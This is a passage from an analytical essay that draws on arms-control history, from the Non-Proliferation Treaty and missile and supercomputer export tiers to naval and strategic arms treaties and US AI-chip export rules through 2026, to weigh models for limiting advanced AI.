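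These guarantees probably did more than Article VI to win over the states that were closest to a bomb. West Germany, Italy, Japan and Australia all had American protection and all eventually joined. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out. The pattern has exceptions, since Pakistan was also an American ally, and Brazil refused mainly because it wanted "peaceful" nuclear explosives and regarded the treaty as an affront to its sovereignty. Still, much of what made the treaty's inequality tolerable was not in its text. In a 1968 study for the State Department, the political scientist Richard Rosecrance warned that a member could lawfully get close to a bomb, withdraw and then build one quickly. He thought the best protection against this was to keep American forces overseas.

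### The general argument

Trager draws a wider lesson from this history: "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful." He applies it to lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator. Some powerful states expect these weapons to be very useful and won't accept the inspections needed to enforce a ban. If even one such state lets them spread, reversing the spread will be much harder than preventing it would have been. He therefore suggests authorising a small number of states to develop and perhaps stockpile them. These states would have a reason to stop others from getting the weapons, because they would want to preserve their special position. States that abstained would receive security guarantees.

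In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager extend the argument to AI with a proposal called "NPT+". It would limit the most powerful AI to a few states, set norms for how those states use it, and compensate everyone else with access to its benefits. For example, other countries might use advanced models over the internet without holding a copy. They call this the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for powerful technologies with military uses.

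Proponents of an agreement with two classes of states argue that it should be easier to achieve than a common limit, partly because it confirms the position of leading states, whose consent matters most. Inspectors can also track chips crossing borders, which is less intrusive than watching what governments do with them at home. Cheating does less harm to the balance of power, because the tenth state to get a weapon changes that balance less than the first did.

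The evidence that nuclear-weapon states will police other states is mixed. Soviet ministers put heavy pressure on Japan to sign the treaty, warning that a Japanese bomb would be a serious matter for Soviet security. American pressure on Israel was gentler. By April 1968, American intelligence suspected that Israel was very close to a bomb. Secretary of State Dean Rusk drafted a letter for President Johnson to send to Israel's prime minister, but Johnson did not sign it, and Rusk sent a letter to the foreign minister instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states tend to overlook violations by their friends. They also expect pressure from companies that want to sell to excluded states.

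A two-class system also does nothing to make the recognised powers careful. In the previous section's example, twenty developers with a 1% risk each produced a total risk of about 18%. If a treaty left only five, the total would fall to about 5%. But if those five raced each other and cut corners until each carried a 4% risk, the total would return to about 18%. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore consider non-proliferation sufficient only if risks level off, so that the leading states eventually have little reason to keep taking risks. They think this happened with nuclear weapons, because an extra warhead adds little once a state can retaliate after any attack. They don't know whether it will happen with AI, and they conclude that it is too early to say which form of agreement is most feasible.

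### Bans that powerful states did accept

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that major powers have never clearly agreed to restrict a potent weapon unless they had a substitute for it. They argue that three apparent exceptions do not contradict this. The superpowers banned biological weapons when they had nuclear ones, which British analysts considered far more useful as a deterrent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit after both superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew once they looked more promising.

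Two cases that appear only in the article's appendix count against the suggestion by Emery-Xu and colleagues that great powers have not submitted to inspections as invasive as the Agency's. Russia and the United States accepted the chemical weapons ban and let international inspectors watch them destroy their stocks. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to admit each other's inspectors.

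Their claim about substitutes still holds, since both countries had nuclear weapons in place of chemical ones, and other missiles on submarines and aircraft. But the claim is very hard to refute, because a government rarely agrees to give up a weapon unless it believes it can manage without it, so a sceptic can find a substitute behind almost any successful ban. The claim is more useful as a prediction that governments will resist a common limit on AI as long as they think nothing else can do the same job.

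The precedent for the two-class approach is also narrow, because it rests mainly on one treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz reports, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States could not have negotiated this treaty in 1946, when it was the only state with the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

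### "Nuclear apartheid"

Indian officials have called the treaty "nuclear apartheid". Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, put the phrase in the title of an essay after India's nuclear tests in 1998. The phrase compares the treaty to a legal order that gives people different rights according to a status they cannot change. The treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state but not India, and neither country's conduct can change that.

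Haksar had made the argument in plainer language thirty years earlier. The treaty subjected non-nuclear states to inspection while exempting nuclear states, and did nothing to stop the superpowers from adding to their arsenals. He compared it to the peace treaty with Japan, which India had refused to sign because it considered that treaty unequal. He wrote that India had as much right to nuclear weapons as anyone, though he thought having them was neither necessary nor desirable.

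India's principles suited its interests. Before seeing any of the amendments, Haksar instructed the delegation in writing to vote for those that strengthened the link with disarmament, and then to explain that they did not go far enough for India to sign. This makes India's statements about what it would have accepted less convincing, but the treaty is just as unequal whatever India's motives were.

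Defenders of the treaty reply that without it, more states would have built nuclear weapons. In the mid-1960s, American intelligence warned that as many as fifteen countries had incentives to build them. Only five more did so, and one of them, South Africa, later gave its weapons up. Scholars disagree about how much of this restraint the treaty caused.

The reply is more persuasive against critics who would have preferred no treaty than against those who wanted a fairer one. The five nuclear-weapon states would not have given up their weapons in 1968, so any agreement had to include that inequality. But they could have accepted compulsory safeguards on their civilian plants, since Washington and London had already offered something close to this, and they could have done without individual vetoes over amendments. Anyone copying the two-class model for another technology should ask which privileges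 the powerful states would refuse to join without, and leave out the rest.

### Who would count as a recognised power in AI?

A nuclear explosion is a good test of membership because it is a single event that other governments can detect. The closest equivalent in AI is a training run above a certain size, but the list of powers would depend heavily on the threshold. At 10^24 FLOP, the United Arab Emirates would qualify, because an institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in 2023. That model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion units of text, and a common rule of thumb multiplies the two figures and then multiplies by six, which gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. At 10^26, the list might include only the United States and China. Governments just below the threshold would have a reason to exaggerate the size of their training runs, and outsiders cannot check the size of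 an old run as easily as they can detect an explosion.

The cut-off date would be just as contentious. China qualified as a nuclear-weapon state by testing a device 26 months before the treaty's cut-off. At recent growth rates, a country whose largest training run is a tenth of the required size could reach that size in under two years. If the date were in the future, ambitious states would have a reason to rush, which the agreement is supposed to prevent. A past date would avoid the rush but reward the states that had raced hardest.

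Governments would also have to decide whether to recognise states or companies. Private firms train most of the largest models, and a company could move its work to a recognised state or sell itself to an owner there. Trained models are much easier to copy than warheads, and a ban on transfers cannot retrieve the many that developers have already published.

The limit for the lower class of states would have to be above zero, because no country will give up AI altogether. Better algorithms allow more capable AI under the same limit, so the recognised powers would have to keep lowering it for everyone else, and each cut would reopen the argument about fairness. The negotiators of the 1968 treaty did not face this problem, because the amount of material needed for a bomb does not fall sharply every year.

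A club could instead admit states according to what they do. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe for a club whose members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to states that did not take part. The club would still divide states into members and non-members, but a state could join by accepting the rules. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, India could become a recognised nuclear power only if the existing ones agreed to amend the treaty.

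## Country-by-country limits set by suppliers of missiles, computers and AI chips

Governments whose companies make a scarce technology can limit what foreign buyers get without the buyers' consent, whereas the non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to their lower status. Every government has authority over its own exporters, and no state has a general right to buy what another makes. A supplier government can therefore set a different limit for each country and change it at any time.

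Supporters of this approach value its speed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took nearly three years from the first American draft to signature, and almost two more to enter into force. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, filed its latest rule on AI chips on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No legislature had to ratify it, and the public could comment only afterwards.

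Supplier limits can also work on states that would never sign a treaty, because they restrict what a state is able to do. If only a few companies make the product, officials can start with those companies' sales records instead of searching a whole country.

### Missiles: 500 kilograms carried 300 kilometres

In 1987 seven industrial democracies announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, an understanding among exporters with no treaty or inspectors. It now has 35 members. Its main threshold covers any rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The founders took 500 kg as the weight of a simple early nuclear warhead, and 300 km as the range a missile would need in the smallest regions where states might use one. Members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports of systems that meet this threshold, and they have agreed not to export the factories that make them.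 They judge systems below the threshold and most components case by case.

The threshold applies to what a missile could do, which may differ from what its maker advertises. China said its M-11 had a range of 280 km with an 800 kg payload. The missile could fly further with a lighter payload, so the United States counted it as above the threshold and imposed sanctions when China transferred M-11 technology to Pakistan. In 1994 China, which has never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, agreed to judge missiles by their "inherent capability".

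The guidelines formally treat member and non-member buyers alike. Members take part in decisions, which need consensus, and receive information about sales that others have refused, but they gain no right to buy anything. In practice, membership can still help a buyer. Russia and India kept the range of their jointly built BrahMos cruise missile to 290 km while India was outside the regime. India joined in 2016, and the next year the partners tested a version that could fly more than 400 km.

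The Missile Technology Control Regime does not limit its members' own missiles. The United States has asked many new members to give up missiles above the regime's threshold, and Argentina abandoned its Condor II project before it joined in 1993. But the nuclear powers in the regime kept their long-range missiles, and so did India. Under a separate arrangement with the United States, South Korea accepted a maximum range of 180 km in 1979 in return for American missile technology. The two governments raised this to 300 km in 2001 and 800 km in 2012, and removed the limits in 2021. North Korea, which did not depend on American suppliers, kept building longer-range missiles and sold some to Iran and Pakistan.

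The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime treated unmanned aircraft like cruise missiles, so exports of the American Reaper drone, which can carry about 1,700 kg, were subject to a presumption of denial. The United States refused armed drones to several Middle Eastern partners, and China sold them its own. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann found that more than half of the countries that acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019 bought them from China. The United States asked the other members to relax the rule for slower drones but could not get consensus, so in July 2020 it decided on its own to review exports of drones that fly below 800 km/h case by case.

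The threshold only partly explains the lost sales. One of China's most successful export models, the Wing Loong II, carries 480 kg, just below the threshold, and the American Predator also fell below it. The United States had also refused some sales that the regime would have let it consider. Still, the episode shows how easily a supplier can loosen a shared limit once a competitor is taking its customers, even if the technology is no safer than before.

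### American supercomputers in the 1990s

Codebreakers and nuclear weapons designers both need fast computers, and in the early 1990s only American and Japanese companies made the fastest ones. In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, with limits on computer speed measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed no individual licence for machines below the relevant limit.

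| Tier | Examples | Limit without a licence, from January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None |
| 2 | South Korea, most of Latin America, Poland | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan, Syria | Near-total embargo |

The split in tier 3 relied on exporters to work out who their customers were. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. It also required the president to wait six months before raising that level.

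Ordinary computers soon exceeded the notification threshold. In 1999 Apple's new desktop, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the rule, and Apple advertised this. The US government had already announced a higher threshold that summer, but the waiting period kept it from taking effect until the following year. The government then raised the licensing limits repeatedly.

| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit, civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
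|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | None (merged with tier 1) | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000 |

The tier 3 limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every sixteen months. American companies pushed for the increases because they wanted to export computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

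Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart had explained in a 1995 study for the government when such a limit makes sense. A limit can do some good if it is set between a floor, the level of computing that buyers can easily get elsewhere, and a ceiling, the level that dangerous uses require. As the floor rises, the gap narrows, and once it closes, no limit can both be enforceable and prevent the dangerous uses.

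The limits also applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could connect many computers below the limit to match the performance of one above it, at least for problems that divide into separate parts. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective, partly for this reason.

Export refusals also encouraged some buyers to build their own technology. After the US government refused India the more powerful of two Cray supercomputers in the 1980s, India set up a national centre to design one. The centre unveiled its first machine, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

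### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that applied country tiers to AI. The rule added up all the advanced chips going to a country, so a buyer could not avoid it by combining small purchases.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and 18 allies | Everyone else, including Poland, India, Israel and Singapore | Macau and states under US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran |
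| Advanced chips | No cap | About 50,000 per country up to the end of 2027 | Presumption of denial |
| Unpublished models trained on more than 10^26 operations | Companies based there may hold them under security rules | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The 18 allies were twelve European countries plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards a country's cap. A middle-tier government could double its cap to 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls, energy and security, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A middle-tier company that met strict security standards could get up to 320,000 chips over two years.

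American cloud companies could build data centers in middle-tier countries if they kept at least half of their AI computing in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, describes the aim as keeping middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the best AI models.

Under the cap, a middle-tier country that gathered most of its allocation in one place could still have trained a model at the rule's own threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The cap allowed each such country computing power equal to 50,000 H100s, which at full speed could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over three weeks. Most countries would have divided the chips among many users, though, and the rule's conditions on computing services and model weights added further obstacles.

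The same cap would have allowed only about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips, according to CSIS, but these would have supplied the same amount of computing, and better algorithms would have let countries do more with it. CSIS concludes that the allowance would have shrunk as hardware improved, but it would have shrunk only relative to the computing available to uncapped countries. A middle-tier government could have had more capable AI every year and still fallen further behind those countries.

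Transferring the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of a model trained above the 10^26 line required a licence, but the rule did not limit the size of training runs. It also covered foreign models if their developers had trained them on chips subject to American controls. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, estimated that the line was about twice the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so it affected no existing model.

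The rule exempted models with published weights and also used them to adjust the threshold. If a developer published a model as capable as an unpublished one trained on 3 × 10^26 operations, the licence requirement would then apply only above 3 × 10^26. The threshold could change without a vote or annual review, which would appeal to anyone drafting a treaty whose threshold has to change. But this mechanism could only raise the threshold, and a Chinese company could have triggered it by publishing a better model.

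### How the middle tier reacted

The tiers divided America's allies. The published list put 17 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32 in the middle tier. The European Commission said on the day of publication that it was concerned about the limits on some EU members. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to resent their middle-tier status "bitterly", and thought Malaysia would suffer most. Malaysia's data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, partly to serve Chinese companies such as TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

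CSIS also objected to telling these countries that they were not allowed to try to train the best models, even though few had any prospect of doing so. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, thought most countries would notice little, because the caps mainly affected the few that wanted very large data centres. Both points are plausible. The treatment of Poland shows why the first matters, since a government can resent a limit that it has no plans to reach, particularly if its neighbour faces no such limit.

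In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the decision followed protests from industry and from American partners and allies. CSIS had predicted that Trump would probably keep the rule and expand it.

### What replaced it

For eighteen months the United States mostly negotiated deals with individual buyers. In November 2025 it approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each for one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. Each approval was more than two and a half times the standard cap for a whole country under the abandoned rule. The United States also eased its terms for China, though sellers had to meet strict conditions. From January 2026, officials would consider applications to sell some chips there, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of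 presuming a refusal, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

Some Chinese companies may have bought better chips through subsidiaries abroad. Quartz (2026) reported concerns about subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence wherever it was located, and that this had been the law since 2023.

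Chinese companies could also rent computing from someone else's data centre abroad. The November 2026 rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), addresses this. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed states. Data centres that already provide such computing have 90 days to obtain a licence. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

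Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H100s by the Diffusion Rule's conversion. Running at full speed, they would take more than four years to perform 10^26 FLOP but only about fifteen days to perform 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The threshold is low enough to slow a Chinese company that wants to compete with the leaders, but much too high to enforce a limit like MIRI's. It also applies separately to each data centre or group of linked centres, so a company could stay below it by renting smaller amounts in several unconnected places.

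The rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if exporters report the sales. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a worse export status. The rule formally abolishes the 2025 tiers and caps along with the licence requirement for model weights, so the United States no longer has a 10^26 threshold for exports.

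The five countries have responded cautiously. Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply with the US rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Singapore's government said that it did not condone companies using the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Malaysia has a lot to lose, having attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects counting on Chinese demand may be at risk. Further controls may follow, since American lawmakers want several in the annual defence bill (Wen, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, 2026).

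### Do refused buyers go to a rival?

Nvidia and Oracle opposed the Diffusion Rule. Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, called it "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Both companies had sales to protect, but critics also argued on strategic grounds that buyers facing caps and paperwork would turn to Chinese suppliers, and that the United States would lose the market and its influence over how other countries use AI.

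Biden's officials replied that China had no chips to spare. Winter-Levy reports that, in their view, Huawei, China's main chip designer, did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were smuggling in foreign ones. CSIS cites an Epoch AI count in which only two of the 263 models with known hardware used Huawei's Ascend chips, while 31 Chinese organisations had relied on Nvidia's.

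CSIS agrees that China could not fill the gap quickly, but doubts that buyers would only choose between two suppliers. It expects some middle-tier countries to design their own modest chips or build on the free models that Chinese companies publish. These countries may become less dependent on the United States without buying Chinese chips.

The best evidence for the officials' side is a deal with G42, an Emirati technology company. After the United States began to require licences for chips going to the Emirates in 2023, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. G42 was wealthy and strongly wanted the best hardware, so other countries might not give up as much. The negotiations also took months, which is why officials wanted standard rules.

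The United States never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so nobody can measure its effect on chip sales or alliances, and the November 2026 rule is only weeks old. The drone and supercomputer cases suggest that the objection is right in the long run, since buyers did find other suppliers or build their own. But AI chips are harder to copy than either, and the figures on Huawei support the officials' reply for early 2025, though they are weaker evidence for the end of 2026. The American advantage will last until Chinese factories can meet demand at home and still have good chips left to export.

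### Rewards for joining, and their limits

A treaty could use supplier limits to reward states for joining. The Diffusion Rule offered twice as many chips to states that signed an arrangement. MIRI's draft would ban chip sales to non-parties, which would likewise give a state a reason to join even if it doesn't fear superintelligence.

Such a reward is only as reliable as the supplier. In early 2025, governments could negotiate with the United States to double their caps on AI chips. The United States scrapped the caps in May, and the Emirates and Saudi Arabia later got better terms through direct deals. Nuclear suppliers similarly weakened the reward for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2008, when they exempted India, a non-member, from their main export condition. Suppliers could write the promise of chips into the treaty, so that withdrawing it would be a breach, but they would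 then lose the freedom to change terms at will, which is much of what attracts them to export controls.

Supplier limits also do not restrict the suppliers themselves. The Diffusion Rule capped the share of their computing that American companies could place abroad, but they could still train a model of any size at home. Limits abroad may be enough if the main danger is a foreign government misusing AI. But if the main danger is a system that escapes its developers' control, the rule placed no limit on training in the country where that was most likely to happen first.

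In principle, Taiwan and the Netherlands could refuse to supply American chip designers above some level of computing power, because those designers depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. Neither government is likely to try, since Taiwan relies on American support against China and the Netherlands relies on the American commitment to NATO. So a limit on the largest American training runs would need American consent, and Washington would probably ask for a Chinese limit in return.

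## Equal and unequal ceilings between rival powers, from battleships to nuclear missiles

A supplier can limit what its customers buy without their consent, but rivals who build their own weapons have to agree to each other's ceilings, and any of them can withdraw. They have mostly either set the same ceiling for each side or fixed roughly the existing balance of forces. The naval powers of the 1920s fixed the existing balance. The United States and the Soviet Union also began that way, in 1972, but soon switched to equal ceilings, which lasted until February 2026.

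### Unequal fleets of equal ships

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and scrap many existing ones. He offered to give up fifteen new American ships, most of them unfinished, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The following February, five powers signed the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922, The World and Japan Database), which combines unequal national totals with uniform limits on each ship.

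| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, total tons | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers, total tons | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Largest capital ship, tons | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Largest gun, inches | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Capital ships of the largest size that fit under the total | 15 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

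The totals set a 5:5:3 ratio among the three largest fleets. The limits on each ship prevented a different kind of race, in which each navy makes its rivals' ships obsolete by building bigger ones. To protect these limits, the treaty also barred the parties' shipyards from building larger warships for countries outside the treaty.

Hughes explained the ratio in a telegram, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He thought the powers could only keep competing or stop where their navies stood. If they argued about what each nation needed, he wrote, they would go back to competitive building. By his count Japan had closer to 50% of American strength, and he offered 60% "to be very liberal". But his count included unfinished ships, of which the United States had a great many, so the "existing" balance partly reflected building plans.

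### Why Japan accepted 60%

Japan's naval staff wanted a fleet 70% as strong as the American one. Its planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's at a 70% ratio, just below that level, and 1.67 times as strong at 60%, which is above it.

Tomosaburo Kato, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, was prepared to concede on the ratio if he got something in return. According to minutes quoted in Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American record from 1936, he told Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that 60% would "rankle in the minds of the Japanese people" unless he could justify it to them. He asked the United States not to strengthen its bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii.

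Hughes accepted a version of this, provided Japan agreed to the whole package. Article XIX froze fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and several Japanese island groups, including Formosa (now Taiwan). It exempted Hawaii, and its boundary at 110° east left Britain free to build a base at Singapore. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian Roger Dingman explains that an American fleet without forward bases would be weaker by the time it met the Japanese one. The freeze therefore restored some of the security Japan lost by accepting the lower ratio.

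Japan had other reasons to sign. It kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted scrapped. The United States could also afford to build far more ships than Japan if the talks failed, so 60% was probably better than Japan would have managed in an open race. Kato also did not know that American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables, which told the American delegation what Japan would settle for.

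### How the ratio became a grievance

When Japan accepted 60%, Vice Admiral Kanji Kato of the Japanese navy, who was not related to the minister, declared, "war with America starts today!" The minister died in 1923, and the vice admiral spent the following years building a faction to fight for 70%.

The dispute reached a crisis over the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which extended limits to cruisers and other smaller warships. American and Japanese negotiators agreed on a compromise that gave Japan 69.75% of American tonnage in these classes overall, but only a little over 60% in heavy cruisers. The United States also agreed to delay its last heavy cruisers until 1938, which kept Japan's actual share in that class at 72.2% in 1935, though it would fall afterward. Kanji Kato, now chief of the naval staff, still insisted on a clear 70% in cruisers, and Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed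 the emperor's help to overrule him. Six weeks after Hamaguchi got the treaty through the Privy Council, a gunman shot him, and he later died of the wound.

By 1934 Japan wanted a "common upper limit" for all three navies instead of the 70% it had sought earlier. *Full Security*, a newspaper report from the time held by Papers Past, quotes Japan's ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, as saying that Japan would discard half its navy in exchange for such a limit. On 29 December Saito gave notice that Japan would end the Washington treaty. His note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, named ending the ratio system as a basic aim. The treaty lapsed for all five powers at the end of 1936.

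Cordell Hull gave the American reply the same day in Hull (1934), *Statement of the Secretary of State*. He argued that nations should have equal security, which did not require equal armaments because their defensive needs differed. The argument was reasonable as well as convenient. The United States had two oceans to defend and Britain had a worldwide empire, so navies of equal size would have made Japan the strongest power in the western Pacific.

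The ratio was only one of several reasons Japan left. Its army had seized Manchuria in 1931, and in 1933 Japan gave notice that it would leave the League of Nations. Officers had murdered politicians they considered weak. Grew (1934), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, blamed expansionists in the armed forces who wanted control of East Asia. He noted that the Japanese press claimed both that the country could not defend itself with less than parity and that its navy could easily beat the American one. The government also encouraged the grievance. *The Method and Main Points of Enlightening Public Opinion* (1934), a Japanese plan from that October, set out how to guide public opinion on the coming naval talks.

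Japan's next steps also suggest that equal numbers were not its main aim. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Grew (1936) relayed press reports that the navy minister had said the new building programme did not seek parity in quantity. Once free of the treaty, Japan built the *Yamato* and *Musashi*, battleships of more than 60,000 tons, so it abandoned the uniform limit on each ship at least as eagerly as the unequal total. A navy that expects to have fewer ships has good reason to want bigger ones. The ratio gave the treaty's Japanese opponents a good slogan, but that is weak evidence that 70%, or even parity, would have kept Japan in.

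### The missile freeze of 1972

Negotiators faced the same problem in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their first agreement on offensive weapons, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Soviet Union had more launchers, so the freeze gave it a higher ceiling.

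| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based, in 1972 | 1,054 | About 1,618 |
| Submarine-based, upper limit | 710 | 950 |
| Both together, after required scrapping | 1,710 | 2,358 |

(The totals are lower than the sums because each side could reach its submarine limit only by scrapping older launchers.)

The United States accepted 73% of the Soviet total because it was ahead in weapons that the agreement did not limit. It had about three times as many heavy bombers and more than twice as many strategic warheads overall. It had also begun to fit missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target (MIRVs), which the Soviet Union had not yet tested. Its aircraft in Europe could reach Soviet territory, and Britain and France had their own nuclear forces. The freeze also required little of the United States, which had no plans to add launchers in those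 five years, whereas the Soviet Union was adding them quickly.

Moscow thought it should have more weapons because of the allied forces. In 1972 it declared that it would feel free to add submarines if Britain and France did, but Washington rejected the claim. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* traces the more basic difficulty of defining equivalent forces to the two countries' alliances. The United States had promised to defend allies overseas, while the Soviet Union's allies were its neighbours, so the two governments needed different forces.

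Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, attacked the inequality. He argued that the Soviet Union would eventually develop MIRVs too, and that its larger missiles could carry more warheads each. The American lead would then disappear while the Soviet advantage in launchers stayed in the agreement. Congress approved SALT I in September 1972, but with Jackson's amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that did not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union on intercontinental forces. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs the following year, so Jackson's worry was sound. The unequal terms would have been a poor bargain in a permanent treaty, but they were a tolerable risk in a five-year freeze. A history from the Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the agreement as a holding action to allow time for further talks.

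### Equal numbers, from Vladivostok to New START

President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry MIRVs.

The two sides made another trade that the equal numbers did not show. The Soviet Union stopped demanding compensation for American aircraft in Europe and for British and French weapons, which the legal scholars Firmage and Henry counted as an advantage for the United States. In return, the Soviet Union kept about 300 very heavy missiles, which had no American equivalent. An equal ceiling was also easier to agree on because it was so high. The United States was already below 2,400, and the Soviet Union was only slightly above it. The agreement therefore had little depth, in the sense used earlier, and Jackson himself complained that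 it permitted too much.

Later agreements kept equal ceilings and gradually lowered them.

| Agreement | What the main ceiling counted | Ceiling for each side |
|---|---|---|
| Vladivostok, 1974 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 |
| SALT II, 1979 | The same | 2,400, falling to 2,250 |
| START, 1991 | Strategic warheads, under agreed counting rules | 6,000 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed strategic warheads | 1,550 |

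SALT II's equal limits did not satisfy its opponents, who had moved from counting launchers to comparing what each missile could carry. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* sets out their view that the United States was falling behind, so even small disparities in particular weapons mattered, while supporters thought the two forces were essentially equal. President Jimmy Carter set the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never voted on it.

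START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 1,540 warheads each on heavy missiles. Only the Soviet Union had such missiles, so the limit required cuts from it alone, and it halved its force from 308 missiles to 154.

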